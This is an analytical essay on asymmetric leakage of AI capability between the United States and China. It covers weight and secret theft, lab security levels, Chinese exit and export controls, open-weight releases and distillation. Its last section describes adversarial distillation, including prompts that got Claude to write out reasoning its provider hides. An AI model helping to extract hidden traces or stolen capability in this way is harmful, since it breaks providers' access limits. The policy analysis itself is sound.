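# Asymmetric leakage between open and closed national AI ecosystems

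## The claim that expected theft limits AI leads, and its two-way assumption

Much of the writing on artificial intelligence (AI) policy concerns the gap between the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI. Some analysts argue that this gap cannot grow very long, because spies will steal the leader's best models soon after they are trained. They reason that governments that expect such theft have less to gain from winning an AI race and less to fear from losing one. Some of these analysts write of "opponents" or "major nations" in general, as if theft worked equally well in both directions, but it may not. If American developers lose technology to Chinese developers much faster than the reverse, the conclusion that theft lowers the stakes of the race should be reexamined.

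Leakage is any unintended transfer of AI capability to a rival. It can happen through theft of files or know-how, departing staff, or distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Leakage does not include voluntary release, such as publishing papers or posting a model for anyone to download (an open-weight model).

### What there is to steal

Training a model means adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until it predicts its data well. The finished numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file and hold nearly everything the model can do. Anyone with that file and suitable chips can run the model. A thief would also need the architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but might infer it from the weights. The research organisation RAND (2024) explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the weights are worth stealing because they combine the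 results of all the inputs that are hard to get, including computing time, data and improvements in method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for what it cost to train GPT-4.

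Both models are old now, and theft becomes even more attractive as training gets more expensive. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written shortly after GPT-4.5 came out, the policy researcher Brundage expected that training runs would soon cost more than Stuxnet. That American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant reportedly cost around a billion dollars.

Thieves can also steal algorithmic secrets, the unpublished techniques for training and running models well, which the weights mostly do not reveal. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks the weights reveal the architecture and not much else, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case a thief could ask the model about them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, give a measure of what the secrets are worth. Across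 language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain each year. Unlike stolen weights, stolen secrets do not give a thief a working model right away, but they can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

A lead of a few months matters little to governments in most industries, but it could matter much more in AI because models may take over most of the work of improving models. A small head start could then widen quickly, and the leading country might turn it into an economic and then a military advantage that nobody could contest. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from December 2025, Delaney estimated a chance of about 70% that China would come to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence, meaning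 AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important domain. On Delaney's account, the outcome depends on the gap in capability rather than on who builds superintelligence first. If China's models stayed nearly as good as American ones, it would probably keep its position even if it got there second.

### The argument in five steps

Written out, the argument that theft limits leads runs as follows.

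1. States can steal frontier models, the most capable of their time.
2. A stolen model soon gives the thief capability comparable to the original's.
3. So no lead can last longer than theft takes.
4. A short lead is worth less to the winner and is less dreadful for the loser.
5. So both sides race less, and both have less reason to attack the other's projects.

The third step is arithmetic. A country's natural lead is the number of months by which it would be ahead if nothing leaked. Its theft lag is the expected time between its reaching a capability and its rival's running a version obtained by leakage. Then:

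lead held = min(natural lead, theft lag)

The theft lag limits a country's lead only when the natural lead is longer. A country with a natural lead of twelve months and a theft lag of three months holds a lead of three months. If its natural lead is only two months, it holds a lead of two months, because the rival's own engineers catch up before theft would help.

Nobody can infer a natural lead from test scores, because the measured lead already reflects any leakage. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, which Covino and Delaney wrote after the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, cited expert estimates that Chinese capabilities were 7 to 10 months behind American ones. That gap is consistent with a natural lead of eight months and negligible theft, but also with a natural lead of two years that leakage has cut by more than half.

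The formula also makes two simplifications, one that can overstate the lead and one that can understate it. First, it uses an average for an uncertain theft lag. Suppose the natural lead is twelve months and theft takes either two months or 22, at even odds. The expected theft lag is twelve months, so the formula gives a lead of twelve. But the leader keeps a lead of two months half the time and twelve the other half, for an average of seven. Second, the formula assumes thieves can steal each new model, and it understates the lead if they get in only once. Suppose a rival steals a three-month-old model, the developer then prevents further theft, and the rival progresses at half the leader's speed on its own. A year later, the rival is nine months behind. Banerjee raises the possibility that a theft would lead developers to tighten security and leave attackers with a single chance, though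 he would not be surprised if they got many.

### Early statements

The argument developed in short forum posts, several of them on LessWrong, a site where people worried about AI risk debate it. By May 2024, the user d0themath had argued there that the ability of China or Russia to steal advanced AI makes war between great powers less likely. The user compared an American lead in military AI to a missile shield. A country about to finish a perfect shield gives its enemies a reason to attack first, because they could no longer retaliate afterwards. China would see an American lead in military AI in much the same way. If China can easily copy the technology, the pressure to act early builds more slowly, so d0themath concluded that for anyone worried about great-power conflict, better security at AI companies is "probably a bad thing".

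The racing half of the argument came up in a thread that was online by November 2024. The user tlevin had proposed that policy on catastrophic AI risk comes down to transparency and security for models that can dramatically speed up research. He thought security mattered because theft would put several actors under enormous pressure to rush. Another user, habryka, a LessWrong developer, doubted this and guessed that the best equilibrium is one where major nations can access each other's models. He gave two reasons, which are easy to confuse.

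One of habryka's two reasons concerned uncertainty about a rival's progress. Two sides may be level while each sees a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being that far behind would be bad enough, each invests more to be safe, the other notices and does the same, and investment keeps rising. A look at the rival's model would stop this. The other reason concerned moats, meaning whatever keeps competitors from catching up. A developer is less tempted to rush ahead recklessly if its opponents can follow almost immediately. Only this second reason is the cap argument. habryka thought it the weaker of the two, and he admitted that he did not know whether hardening, which means raising security to lengthen the theft lag, makes a race better or worse on balance.

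habryka had compared the matter to knowing how many warheads the other side has. tlevin replied that counting a rival's warheads does not hand them over, and that warheads are little help in building more warheads, whereas a stolen model can do research. (He also worked through a numerical scenario in which theft speeds the race up, and another participant objected that the thing to ask is when strong security arrives, not whether.)

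*Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, a post by Jordan on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers two extreme cases. If anyone can steal any model, nobody gains profit or power by training one, so only a philanthropist would do it. If theft is impossible, the first to build human-level AI could dominate everyone else, so everyone races to build it. Jordan then notes that this reasoning conflicts with what investors did. State spies could almost certainly steal the leading companies' models, which should have kept investors away, but they had already given OpenAI $40 billion.

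The most likely answer is that investors and governments want different things. Investors want revenue, and a foreign intelligence service that copies a model takes little of it. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia, which lacks the chips and the economies of scale, could undercut OpenAI on price. China is a harder case because it has large AI companies of its own. Governments want an edge over other governments, which theft removes. Expected theft could therefore discourage a state programme but have little effect on the commercial race, which has produced the models so far.

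### Where the steps are open to doubt

Few people who follow the subject think that AI companies can keep a determined state out today. habryka said that protecting weights from such attackers would be an unprecedented achievement in computer security. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reported a security expert's estimate that even after a private crash programme on security, China could probably still get the weights if it made them its top priority. Brundage accepts that security is poor now but thinks weights in particular are defensible. A model with a trillion parameters takes up terabytes, and almost nobody, including researchers, needs direct access to the file because they can send the model queries. A data centre can therefore restrict what flows out through its cables. Secrets are harder to protect because an engineer can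 memorise one and explain it in a sentence or two, and Brundage expects that protecting most of them would cost too much. If he is right, money could lengthen the American theft lag for weights, but the lag for secrets will stay short.

A stolen model may not soon give the thief comparable capability, because running it takes chips. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even with the same models. Much also depends on which model is stolen. Aschenbrenner thought that GPT-4's weights without the recipe would do little for the Chinese government. He worried more about the theft of a model able to automate AI research, which China could immediately use to develop its own successors. Banerjee, Covino and Delaney likewise see the danger in models that companies use internally and have not released. In Banerjee's illustration, such a model makes a company's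 research five times faster, and a thief with enough chips gets the same speedup. Where open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months, a thief would gain little from stealing a model that is already public.

Whether a lead is short depends on the pace of progress. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a three-month lead would amount to two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and the follower might face a different class of weapon. *Situational Awareness* argues that a lead of even months on superintelligence could mean a decisive military advantage. The cap that theft places on leads is therefore reassuring only if the theft lag shrinks as research speeds up.

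Aschenbrenner accepts most of the first three steps but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a lead of one to two years leaves a margin to get safety right, while a lead of one to two months means a breakneck arms race with no room for caution. habryka's point about moats concerns the decision to start sprinting, which someone makes well before the end by asking what a win would be worth. Aschenbrenner is describing two sides that are already near the end and know the other is close. Both could be right about different moments, in which case expected theft would slow the race early on but intensify it near the end.

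### A theft lag for each direction

In *Situational Awareness*, technology leaks from San Francisco and London to Beijing. The leak in d0themath's post runs in the same direction, though d0themath also invites readers to imagine Anthropic and OpenAI as Chinese companies. Delaney assumes for simplicity that the United States leads, and adds that similar dynamics could apply with the roles swapped. habryka makes the general claim, about opponents who can catch up with each other, and only this version requires theft to work for whoever is behind.

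The role of the two-way assumption is easier to see if each direction of theft has its own lag. The American theft lag is the time between an American developer reaching a capability and China running a leaked version. The Chinese theft lag is the time between a Chinese developer reaching a capability and the United States running a leaked version. The lead held is the smaller of the leader's natural lead and the leader's theft lag. The figures below are invented for illustration.

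| | United States naturally 12 months ahead | China naturally 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | United States leads by 12 | China leads by 12 |
| Both theft lags 3 months | United States leads by 3 | China leads by 3 |
| American lag 3 months, Chinese lag 18 | United States leads by 3 | China leads by 12 |

The bottom row is a one-sided cap. It matches the row above it in the column where the United States is ahead, because only the American lag limits the lead there, however well Chinese developers guard their work. Someone who looked only at present conditions could conclude that the Chinese lag does not matter.

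This matters because governments make choices based partly on where they may end up. Aschenbrenner thinks that China may be able to outbuild the United States in power and data centres, so a Chinese lead is plausible. An American official who believes in two-way theft can view that prospect fairly calmly, since the United States would trail by three months at most. An official who believes in one-way theft, as in the bottom row, would expect to trail by a year. One-way theft helps China both by preventing a long American lead and by leaving any Chinese lead intact. In that case, the claim that a short lead is less valuable to win and less dreadful to lose holds only when the United States is ahead. The stakes are still smaller than they would be without theft, and a one-sided cap may still have some calming effect.

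Expected theft affects policy through what policymakers believe, more than through what is true. If American intelligence can copy Chinese models within weeks but policymakers do not know it, they will act as if the theft lag for Chinese models were long. When a Chinese developer posts its weights, Americans get the model without theft, so a long lag does little harm to the United States while the releases continue. But the developer or its government can end the releases, and would have the most reason to do so after taking the lead.

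### More leaked, more usable, better seen

People who call leakage asymmetric can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

People who call leakage asymmetric may mean that more technology leaks in one direction than in the other, or that it leaks sooner. The obvious cause is a difference in security, meaning how hard a developer or country makes it for outsiders and insiders to take its technology. A less obvious cause is that thieves target whoever has the better technology. We would expect a long list of Chinese thefts from American companies if America were careless, but also if it were merely ahead.

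Or they may mean that one side can make more use of what leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief without them could still sell it or use it to fill a particular gap. This is also true of weights, though less strictly. A country could get its copy within weeks but have so few chips to run it on that its research gains little. Its theft lag would be short by the definition, but the leader would keep most of the practical advantage.

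The third meaning concerns what each side can see of the other. Seeing and copying often go together, since a spy who steals the weights also learns how good the model is, but an informant can report a project's progress without copying anything. Delaney expects that the United States will not have the security to stop China from tracking technical developments inside American projects. If Chinese projects are more opaque, the worry habryka described, that a rival may be well ahead and cannot be checked, applies mostly to Americans. Seeing more of a rival's progress does not always help. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a game-theoretic result about rival firms in a race that ends in disaster unless they stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop unconditionally.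 Stopping sustains itself only when detection is fast enough. If that result carries over to states, slightly better detection could make a government less willing to stop first.

The three need not favor the same country. China could take more from American companies than it loses, gain less from each theft because it is short of chips, and still see more of its rival's AI work than its rival sees of China's.

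Several questions remain open. The length of each lag is hard to measure because the most successful thefts go unreported. It is also unclear whether technology leaves the United States because the country is open or because it is ahead. If it is because the country is ahead, the flow would reverse if China took the lead. How much does a stolen file help a country that is short of chips, and can copying ever carry a follower past the leader? If the cap is one-sided, which of the two governments does it push towards racing, towards hardening, or towards a preventive strike, an attack on the rival's project before the balance of power shifts?

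## What is open and what is closed in American and Chinese AI

Software developers regard China as open and the United States as closed, because anyone can download many of China's best models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of theirs. Counterintelligence officers take the opposite view. American AI companies hire from all over the world and their staff travel and change jobs freely, while a senior researcher in Hangzhou may need permission to travel. Both descriptions are accurate, but they concern different parts of the business, only some of which a rival can exploit to copy a model.

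### Six layers of openness

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes model release as a gradient. At one end, nobody outside the developer can use the model. Further along, anyone may download and modify the weights, under licences of varying strictness. Few developers also share their training data and code, which many people consider necessary for true open source. The gradient covers only the model, but what a rival can learn also depends on published research, paid access, how freely staff move, how well the lab guards its systems, and how far the state can direct the company.

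| Layer | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Frontier labs keep most training methods secret | Many labs publish detailed technical reports |
| Weights | Best models closed, some weaker ones released | Many of the best released, some flagships withheld |
| Paid access | On sale in most countries, though not in China | On sale at home and abroad |
| Movement of staff | International hiring, free departure | Senior staff reportedly need permission to go abroad |
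| Lab security | Not built to stop a determined state | Little public information |
| State's reach into firms | Occasional and contested | Broad legal powers, plus informal instructions |

The row on weights would have been different a few years ago. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, many Chinese labs built their models on Llama, the open-weight family from the American company Meta. Meinhardt and colleagues found that by December 2025, 22 open models from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, where users compare and rate answers. Publishing has shifted in the same direction. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture and training details from its 2023 report on the model. DeepSeek has described its methods at length, including an efficient version of mixture of experts, a design that saves computing power by using only part of the model for each token.

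The layers also affect one another. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, quote Li Zixuan, a product director at the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), on why his company gives its weights away. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024, until DeepSeek's success changed the leadership's mind. Li cites both publicity and trust. He says a Chinese company that offers Americans only an API (application programming interface) will not get into the market, because "people just don't accept your API". An API lets a customer's software send queries to a model on the developer's machines, so the customer's data goes to the developer. A customer who has the weights can run the model on its own machines and keep the data there. If Li is right, Chinese labs release their weights partly because foreigners distrust China.

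### Closed weights in American labs

American frontier labs do not publish their best weights, but that does not make the weights hard to steal. RAND's report on securing model weights provides the usual measure of this risk, defining five security levels by the attacker a lab could probably stop. A lab at level 1 can stop amateurs, at level 2 lone professionals looking for easy targets, and at level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. A lab at level 4 can stop a standard operation by a leading intelligence service, which RAND pictures as about a hundred people working for a year with up to $10 million. A lab at level 5 can stop a top-priority operation by one of the very best services, with perhaps a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND expected reaching level 5 to take years and require help from the government's security agencies.

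The labs have admitted that they are well short of that. When Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025, it aimed them at criminals, corporate spies and most insiders. The protections explicitly excluded state programmes that single the company out, so Anthropic was not claiming level 4. Around the same time, Brundage wrote that some companies acknowledge they cannot yet stop sophisticated states but are working towards it, and that others do not aim to. Government help has not made up the difference. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said at a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". The White House has told security agencies to help protect American AI from foreign threats, but it has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence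 framework like the one it has for quantum computing.

Selling AI on a large scale makes secrecy harder to maintain. In Brundage's account, no American company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none can accept a security measure that halves the speed of its research or drives its researchers to a rival. Dividing knowledge into compartments means that fewer people look at each problem. The companies cannot require security clearances for everyone, because too many of the people they depend on are not American citizens. A careless company may also suffer no loss of reputation, since a theft may never become known. Serving customers worldwide further exposes the models, because the weights have to be stored in many data centres and strangers may collect the models' answers for distillation.

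Still, something can be heavily used and kept secret. Brundage's example is the private keys that secure internet commerce. Billions of people rely on them and a stolen one could be worth a fortune, yet their holders routinely keep them safe. Hardly anyone needs to handle the keys directly, which is also true of weights but not of training methods.

The American state can also close a layer, as it did briefly in June 2026. An executive order of 2 June asked AI companies to submit new models to a voluntary 30-day test for hacking ability before public release. According to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, Anthropic then released Fable, a reportedly safer version of its model Mythos, without going through the test. The Commerce Department responded by imposing export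 controls on both models, on 12 June according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). The controls barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from the models. The department cancelled the controls after three weeks of talks with the company.

For those three weeks, an American agency cut a company off from its foreign customers and kept some of the company's staff away from its main products. Most descriptions of the American system as open don't account for this much government control. But the agency was worried about hacking by the models' users, and its actions did not make the weights harder to steal. It also acted without a general rule on weights. In January 2025 the government had issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but not published weights. Cheung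 and Wang note that the government withdrew the rule two days before its start date and has not replaced it.

### Permission to leave China

The evidence about Chinese controls varies in strength. Some measures are published law, others are instructions that foreign journalists have reported from unnamed sources, and a few are ideas that officials or scholars have raised but nobody has enacted.

| Date | Measure | Status |
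|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Advice to AI executives not to travel to the United States | Reported practice |
| Probably March 2025 | DeepSeek staff hand in their passports | Reported practice |
| April 2026 | Leading AI firms told to refuse American capital without clearance | Reported practice |
| By May 2026 | Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus blocked | Government decision |
| May 2026 | Exit permission extended to other private AI firms | Reported practice |
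| 1 July 2026 | Limits on sending technical staff abroad | Law in force |
| July 2026 | Treating AI leaks as a national-security crime | Only discussed |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology-export rules | Law in force |
| September 2026 | Exit permission for some executives' families | Reported practice |
| 16 October 2026 | Registration before exporting listed technologies | In force until the final rules |
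| 16 October 2026 | Export limits on 23 AI technologies | Official draft |

The travel curbs began as advice. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* reports that in March 2025 Chinese officials warned AI executives against visiting the United States, out of concern about data leaks, technology theft and poaching. The officials also feared that the American authorities might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. That article, from May 2026, says that DeepSeek staff began giving up their passports in March, "earlier this year", which would mean March 2026. But it also says this happened shortly after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, which was in January 2025, so March 2025 is more likely.

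In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that the curbs had spread to more private companies, including Alibaba. Top researchers were to hand their passports to their employers, on the grounds that their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. The Next Web adds that staff are sometimes told this is company policy and sometimes that it is government guidance, and that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. The requirement works as an exit ban without court review. These reports rest on a handful of unnamed sources, so the broad pattern is more certain than the number of people affected.

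Chinese law provides some basis for requiring AI researchers to hand in their passports. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, requires people who handle state secrets to get approval before going abroad. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, extended the definition of espionage beyond classified material to other documents and data that bear on national security. The Data Security Law of 2021 and its accompanying rules require companies to pass a government review before exporting data the state considers important. None of these laws singles out AI researchers, though, and a company's commercial secret is not automatically a state secret. Whether a private engineer must hand in a passport therefore depends on what an official or an employer thinks the engineer knows.

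Two sets of rules from 2026 bring Chinese law closer to the practice. The first, on outbound investment, took effect on 1 July. According to a translation in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, it restricts "dispatching technical personnel across borders", and also training or guiding people abroad, where the work relates to prohibited exports. This means a company can no longer get around an export ban by sending an engineer abroad to explain the technology. The second set took effect on 15 September and lets the authorities stop citizens who have broken technology-export rules from leaving. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian says that officials can define such offences loosely, and that outsiders will learn how far the power extends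 only when there are cases. The scope of both sets depends on China's export-control rules, so they cover more AI researchers when the government adds AI technologies to its export list.

The Chinese state has treated companies much as it has treated people. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had been moving out of China when Meta bought it for $2 billion. The Chinese government made Meta undo the purchase. According to FDD, the government was still investigating in July 2026 whether Manus had broken export-control law by trying to leave. In late April, the government's planning agency and other departments had also told AI companies, including Moonshot AI and ByteDance, not to accept American investment without prior clearance.

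### Leaks or emigration

Holding a researcher's passport stops them from taking a job in California or talking too freely at a conference there. But it is not clear that this prevents leaks, because anyone willing to betray an employer can do so from home by copying a file, describing a method over an encrypted call, or meeting a foreign agent in Beijing. Travel is a minor worry for model weights, since a file of several terabytes is more likely to leave through a network than in a suitcase.

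The latest extension suggests that officials are largely concerned about emigration. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of another Bloomberg report, says that in September 2026 some executives at AI and chip companies learned that their spouses and children now also need permission to travel. Most of these relatives know no company secrets, so keeping them in China does little to protect technology, but it gives executives who travel abroad a strong reason to return. The same report attributes part of the officials' alarm to the Manus deal, in which a foreign buyer would have acquired a team along with its product.

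Stopping emigration does prevent one kind of leak. Departing staff know algorithmic secrets, and unlike a stolen document, someone who joins a foreign lab can explain them for years, answer questions and help fix problems. The curbs probably slow the spread of know-how out of China but do little to protect weights. Since many of these companies publish their methods anyway, the curbs make more sense as a way to keep scarce engineers than as a way to prevent leaks.

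It is uncertain how many people would have left without the passport curbs. The Next Web reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and the curbs cover only the last year or so of that period. Some prominent people had also moved to China, including Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to lead a generously funded institute in Beijing. Bloomberg's reporters suggest that the curbs may backfire by pushing ambitious people to move abroad before they are important enough to need permission. China would then lose some of its best young researchers, though they would know few secrets.

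American companies have no comparable control over their employees. The Australian Institute of International Affairs considers such restrictions unthinkable in Western democracies, where private-sector researchers can ordinarily leave for a better job. It adds that nobody has publicly reported a high-profile move from a Western AI company to a Chinese one. If that is right, the United States has so far lost little top talent to China through this freedom, though a less prominent engineer who knows a valuable method could move unnoticed.

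### Controls on releasing models

Until the summer of 2026, the Chinese government restrained AI researchers and companies but did little to restrain their models. On 7 July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The talks covered both closed and open-weight models, including some unreleased ones, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*. The sources stressed that officials had not decided anything and that any limits might apply only to future models.

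Officials at these meetings also suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law of 2015. FDD adds that they discussed harsher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models. Neither idea appears in the rules that followed.

Legal scholars had already suggested how to limit releases. At a May round table held by a division of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file paperwork. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Technology at the core of national security would in principle stay closed, or would open only within strict limits. Cheung and Wang found that by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the logic of tiers to ordinary readers. They concluded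 in August that the idea was still under discussion and that none of it was in legislation.

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry went further. They proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Effective immediately and until the final list comes into force, anyone exporting a technology on the draft must register first. This requirement covers selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad, and cases in which its owner comes under foreign control, as Manus did.

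The draft sets thresholds for large models: more than 10^26 calculations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the top ten in the world. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) takes these thresholds from a post by the CCTV account. Models trained on what the state calls "important data" would face restrictions whatever their size, and companies could not export models trained on "core data". AI agents built mainly for defence or core government work would also have to stay in China.

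For most models, though, publishing the weights remains one of the easiest ways to export them. The ministry's spokesperson (商务部, 2026) said that companies that open-source restricted AI technology will get a nearly automatic licence, and that technology already in the public domain falls outside the controls. Selling access through an API, a website or an app also falls outside them. Installing a restricted model abroad counts as an export, with an easier procedure for lower-risk cases such as a company's own overseas cloud. A Chinese developer could therefore find it simpler to publish a frontier model's weights than to install the model on a foreign customer's servers.

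The controls look better suited to preventing foreigners from acquiring a company, its staff or its unpublished technology, and to letting officials know what is going abroad. They would make no sense as a way to keep capability secret from the United States. The spokesperson gave another purpose, keeping dangerous capabilities such as AI that writes malicious code out of the wrong hands. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links this to Chinese worries about Mythos and cyberattacks. Early practice has been permissive. The CCTV account reported within a week of the announcement that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to open-source their models and license them overseas. But the ministry can amend the list, and once every release needs a licence, officials can block a release by refusing to license it.

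### Kimi K3 and Qwen 3 Max

Two release decisions show that a company's nationality is a poor predictor of what it will do. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, nine days after the Reuters report on possible limits. In blind tests by developers, the model beat every rival at coding the visible part of websites. Moonshot posted the full weights on 27 July, a day early. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised the Chinese government still allowed the release of such a capable model.

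Alibaba, by contrast, keeps the weights of Qwen 3 Max closed and sells access through its API, although it has released most of its other models. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports from January 2026 of an internal dispute in which the technical team wanted to release the weights in full and managers cared more about API revenue. ByteDance also keeps its Doubao models closed. These decisions came before the October draft, which would have given Alibaba a nearly automatic licence to publish.

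The two companies' businesses explain the difference well enough. Alibaba has a large cloud division and can earn money by running its model for customers. Moonshot has less computing power to serve users worldwide and a greater need to build a reputation, so it has more reason to give its model away. Meinhardt and colleagues found that researchers at Chinese labs see open release as a way to gain credibility abroad. Competition also encourages open release. In June 2025 Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, began to release its weights too.

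The Chinese government has its own reasons to approve of open release. Developers elsewhere can use their own hardware to improve Chinese models, while China has only 5% of America's computing power, according to what DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026. Chinese chip makers can tune their products to a published model. Government and military users can run it offline on classified data, without depending on a supplier who could cut them off. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models gives little away, because few people have the computing power to run them on a threatening scale, and the only country that does, the United States, already has better models.

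The engineer's argument depends on China being behind. If a Chinese lab built the best model in the world, the United States would have both the computers to run it and a reason to want it. Kimi K3 shows that in July 2026 the Chinese government was willing to let a near-frontier model be released openly, but not how it would treat a model that was clearly ahead. The "top ten in the world" threshold in the October draft suggests that officials have begun to consider that question.

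### What Americans gain from Chinese releases

American businesses have quickly adopted Chinese models. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) names Airbnb, Coinbase and DoorDash among the companies that now run them internally, and FDD mentions reports that Microsoft was considering a DeepSeek model hosted in the United States. Companies choose these models mostly for their price. A company that runs the weights itself also keeps its data in house, can adapt the model to its own work, and does not lose the model if relations between the two governments worsen.

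In the year to August 2025, models from Chinese developers made up 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with 15.8% for models from American developers. Of the new models adapted from existing ones and posted there in September 2025, 63% were based on a Chinese model. These figures cover users worldwide, including those in China, and a downloaded model may never be used.

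The leading American labs gain less, because they have stronger models of their own, but they can still use the research. DeepSeek's papers explain how to train and run large models cheaply, and a lab with ten or twenty times the computing power could apply the same savings on a larger scale. It is hard to establish how much American labs have taken from Chinese papers, since the labs rarely publish their methods. *How China Is Stealing America's AI* argues that cheap Chinese models, which it says owe much to distillation, also hurt American companies by undermining the return on the roughly $700 billion they are spending this year on data centres, chips and computing power. On that view, American users benefit at the expense of the companies that keep the country ahead in AI.

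Released weights put another limit on a lead. Call the time between a developer's finishing a model and publishing its weights the release delay. Then:

lead held = min(natural lead, theft lag, release delay)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States would need 12 months to match a Chinese model through its own work and 18 months to steal it. If Chinese developers publish their weights two months after finishing a model, the United States trails by two months without any spying. If they stop publishing, it trails by 12. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, although it must have had a working version for some time before the launch.

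As long as the release delay is short, an American spy has little reason to steal the weights of a model like Kimi K3. Closed models such as Qwen 3 Max and Doubao would still be worth stealing, as would any better models that a lab uses internally but has not released. So would the training data and most of the training methods, since published weights do not include them and a technical report contains only what the company chose to disclose. An intelligence service would also want to know what a lab plans to build next and whether it will publish the result.

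Under the new licensing system, the Chinese government could lengthen the release delay for every company at once. The United States would then depend on whatever access to Chinese labs its intelligence services already had. Such access takes years to build, so the services would have to start while most Chinese models were still free to download.

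## Distillation through commercial access to American models

A company that sells a model's answers also sells material for training a competing model. Chinese developers cannot download the weights of Claude, GPT or Gemini, but they can ask these models questions, save the answers and train their own models on them. This is called distillation, and the model that answers is the teacher and the model being trained is the student. Most distillation is ordinary engineering. American labs distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI offers its business customers tools for doing the same. The dispute with China is over adversarial distillation, which is done at scale in violation of the provider's terms and access limits but requires no break-in. American companies have published figures on it.

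### How answers train a student

A developer can use a stronger model, called a teacher, at several stages of training its own model. In pre-training, the developer's model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good solutions to particular problems. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems itself, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes four uses of a teacher in these stages.

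The first is synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. The developer sends the teacher perhaps a million prompts, throws away the poor answers, and trains the student to predict the rest one token at a time. For each answer, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, and p is the probability the student assigned to that token given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. A token adds 2.3 to the loss if the student gave it a 10% probability, but only 0.1 if the student gave it 90%. After training on enough examples, the student answers similar prompts much as the teacher would.

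In the original technique, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gave "doctor" 60% and "physician" 35%, the student would learn that both fit. A customer sees only the word that the teacher chose. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that American providers do not expose enough for the original technique, so what people now call distillation is mostly training on synthetic data. (Interconnects is his newsletter.)

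Reasoning traces are an especially valuable kind of synthetic data. A modern model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and this trace contains intermediate steps that the answer leaves out. American labs usually hide the trace and show the customer a summary. Distillers therefore try to get the model to reveal the trace or write a plausible substitute. Anthropic found prompts from DeepSeek that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

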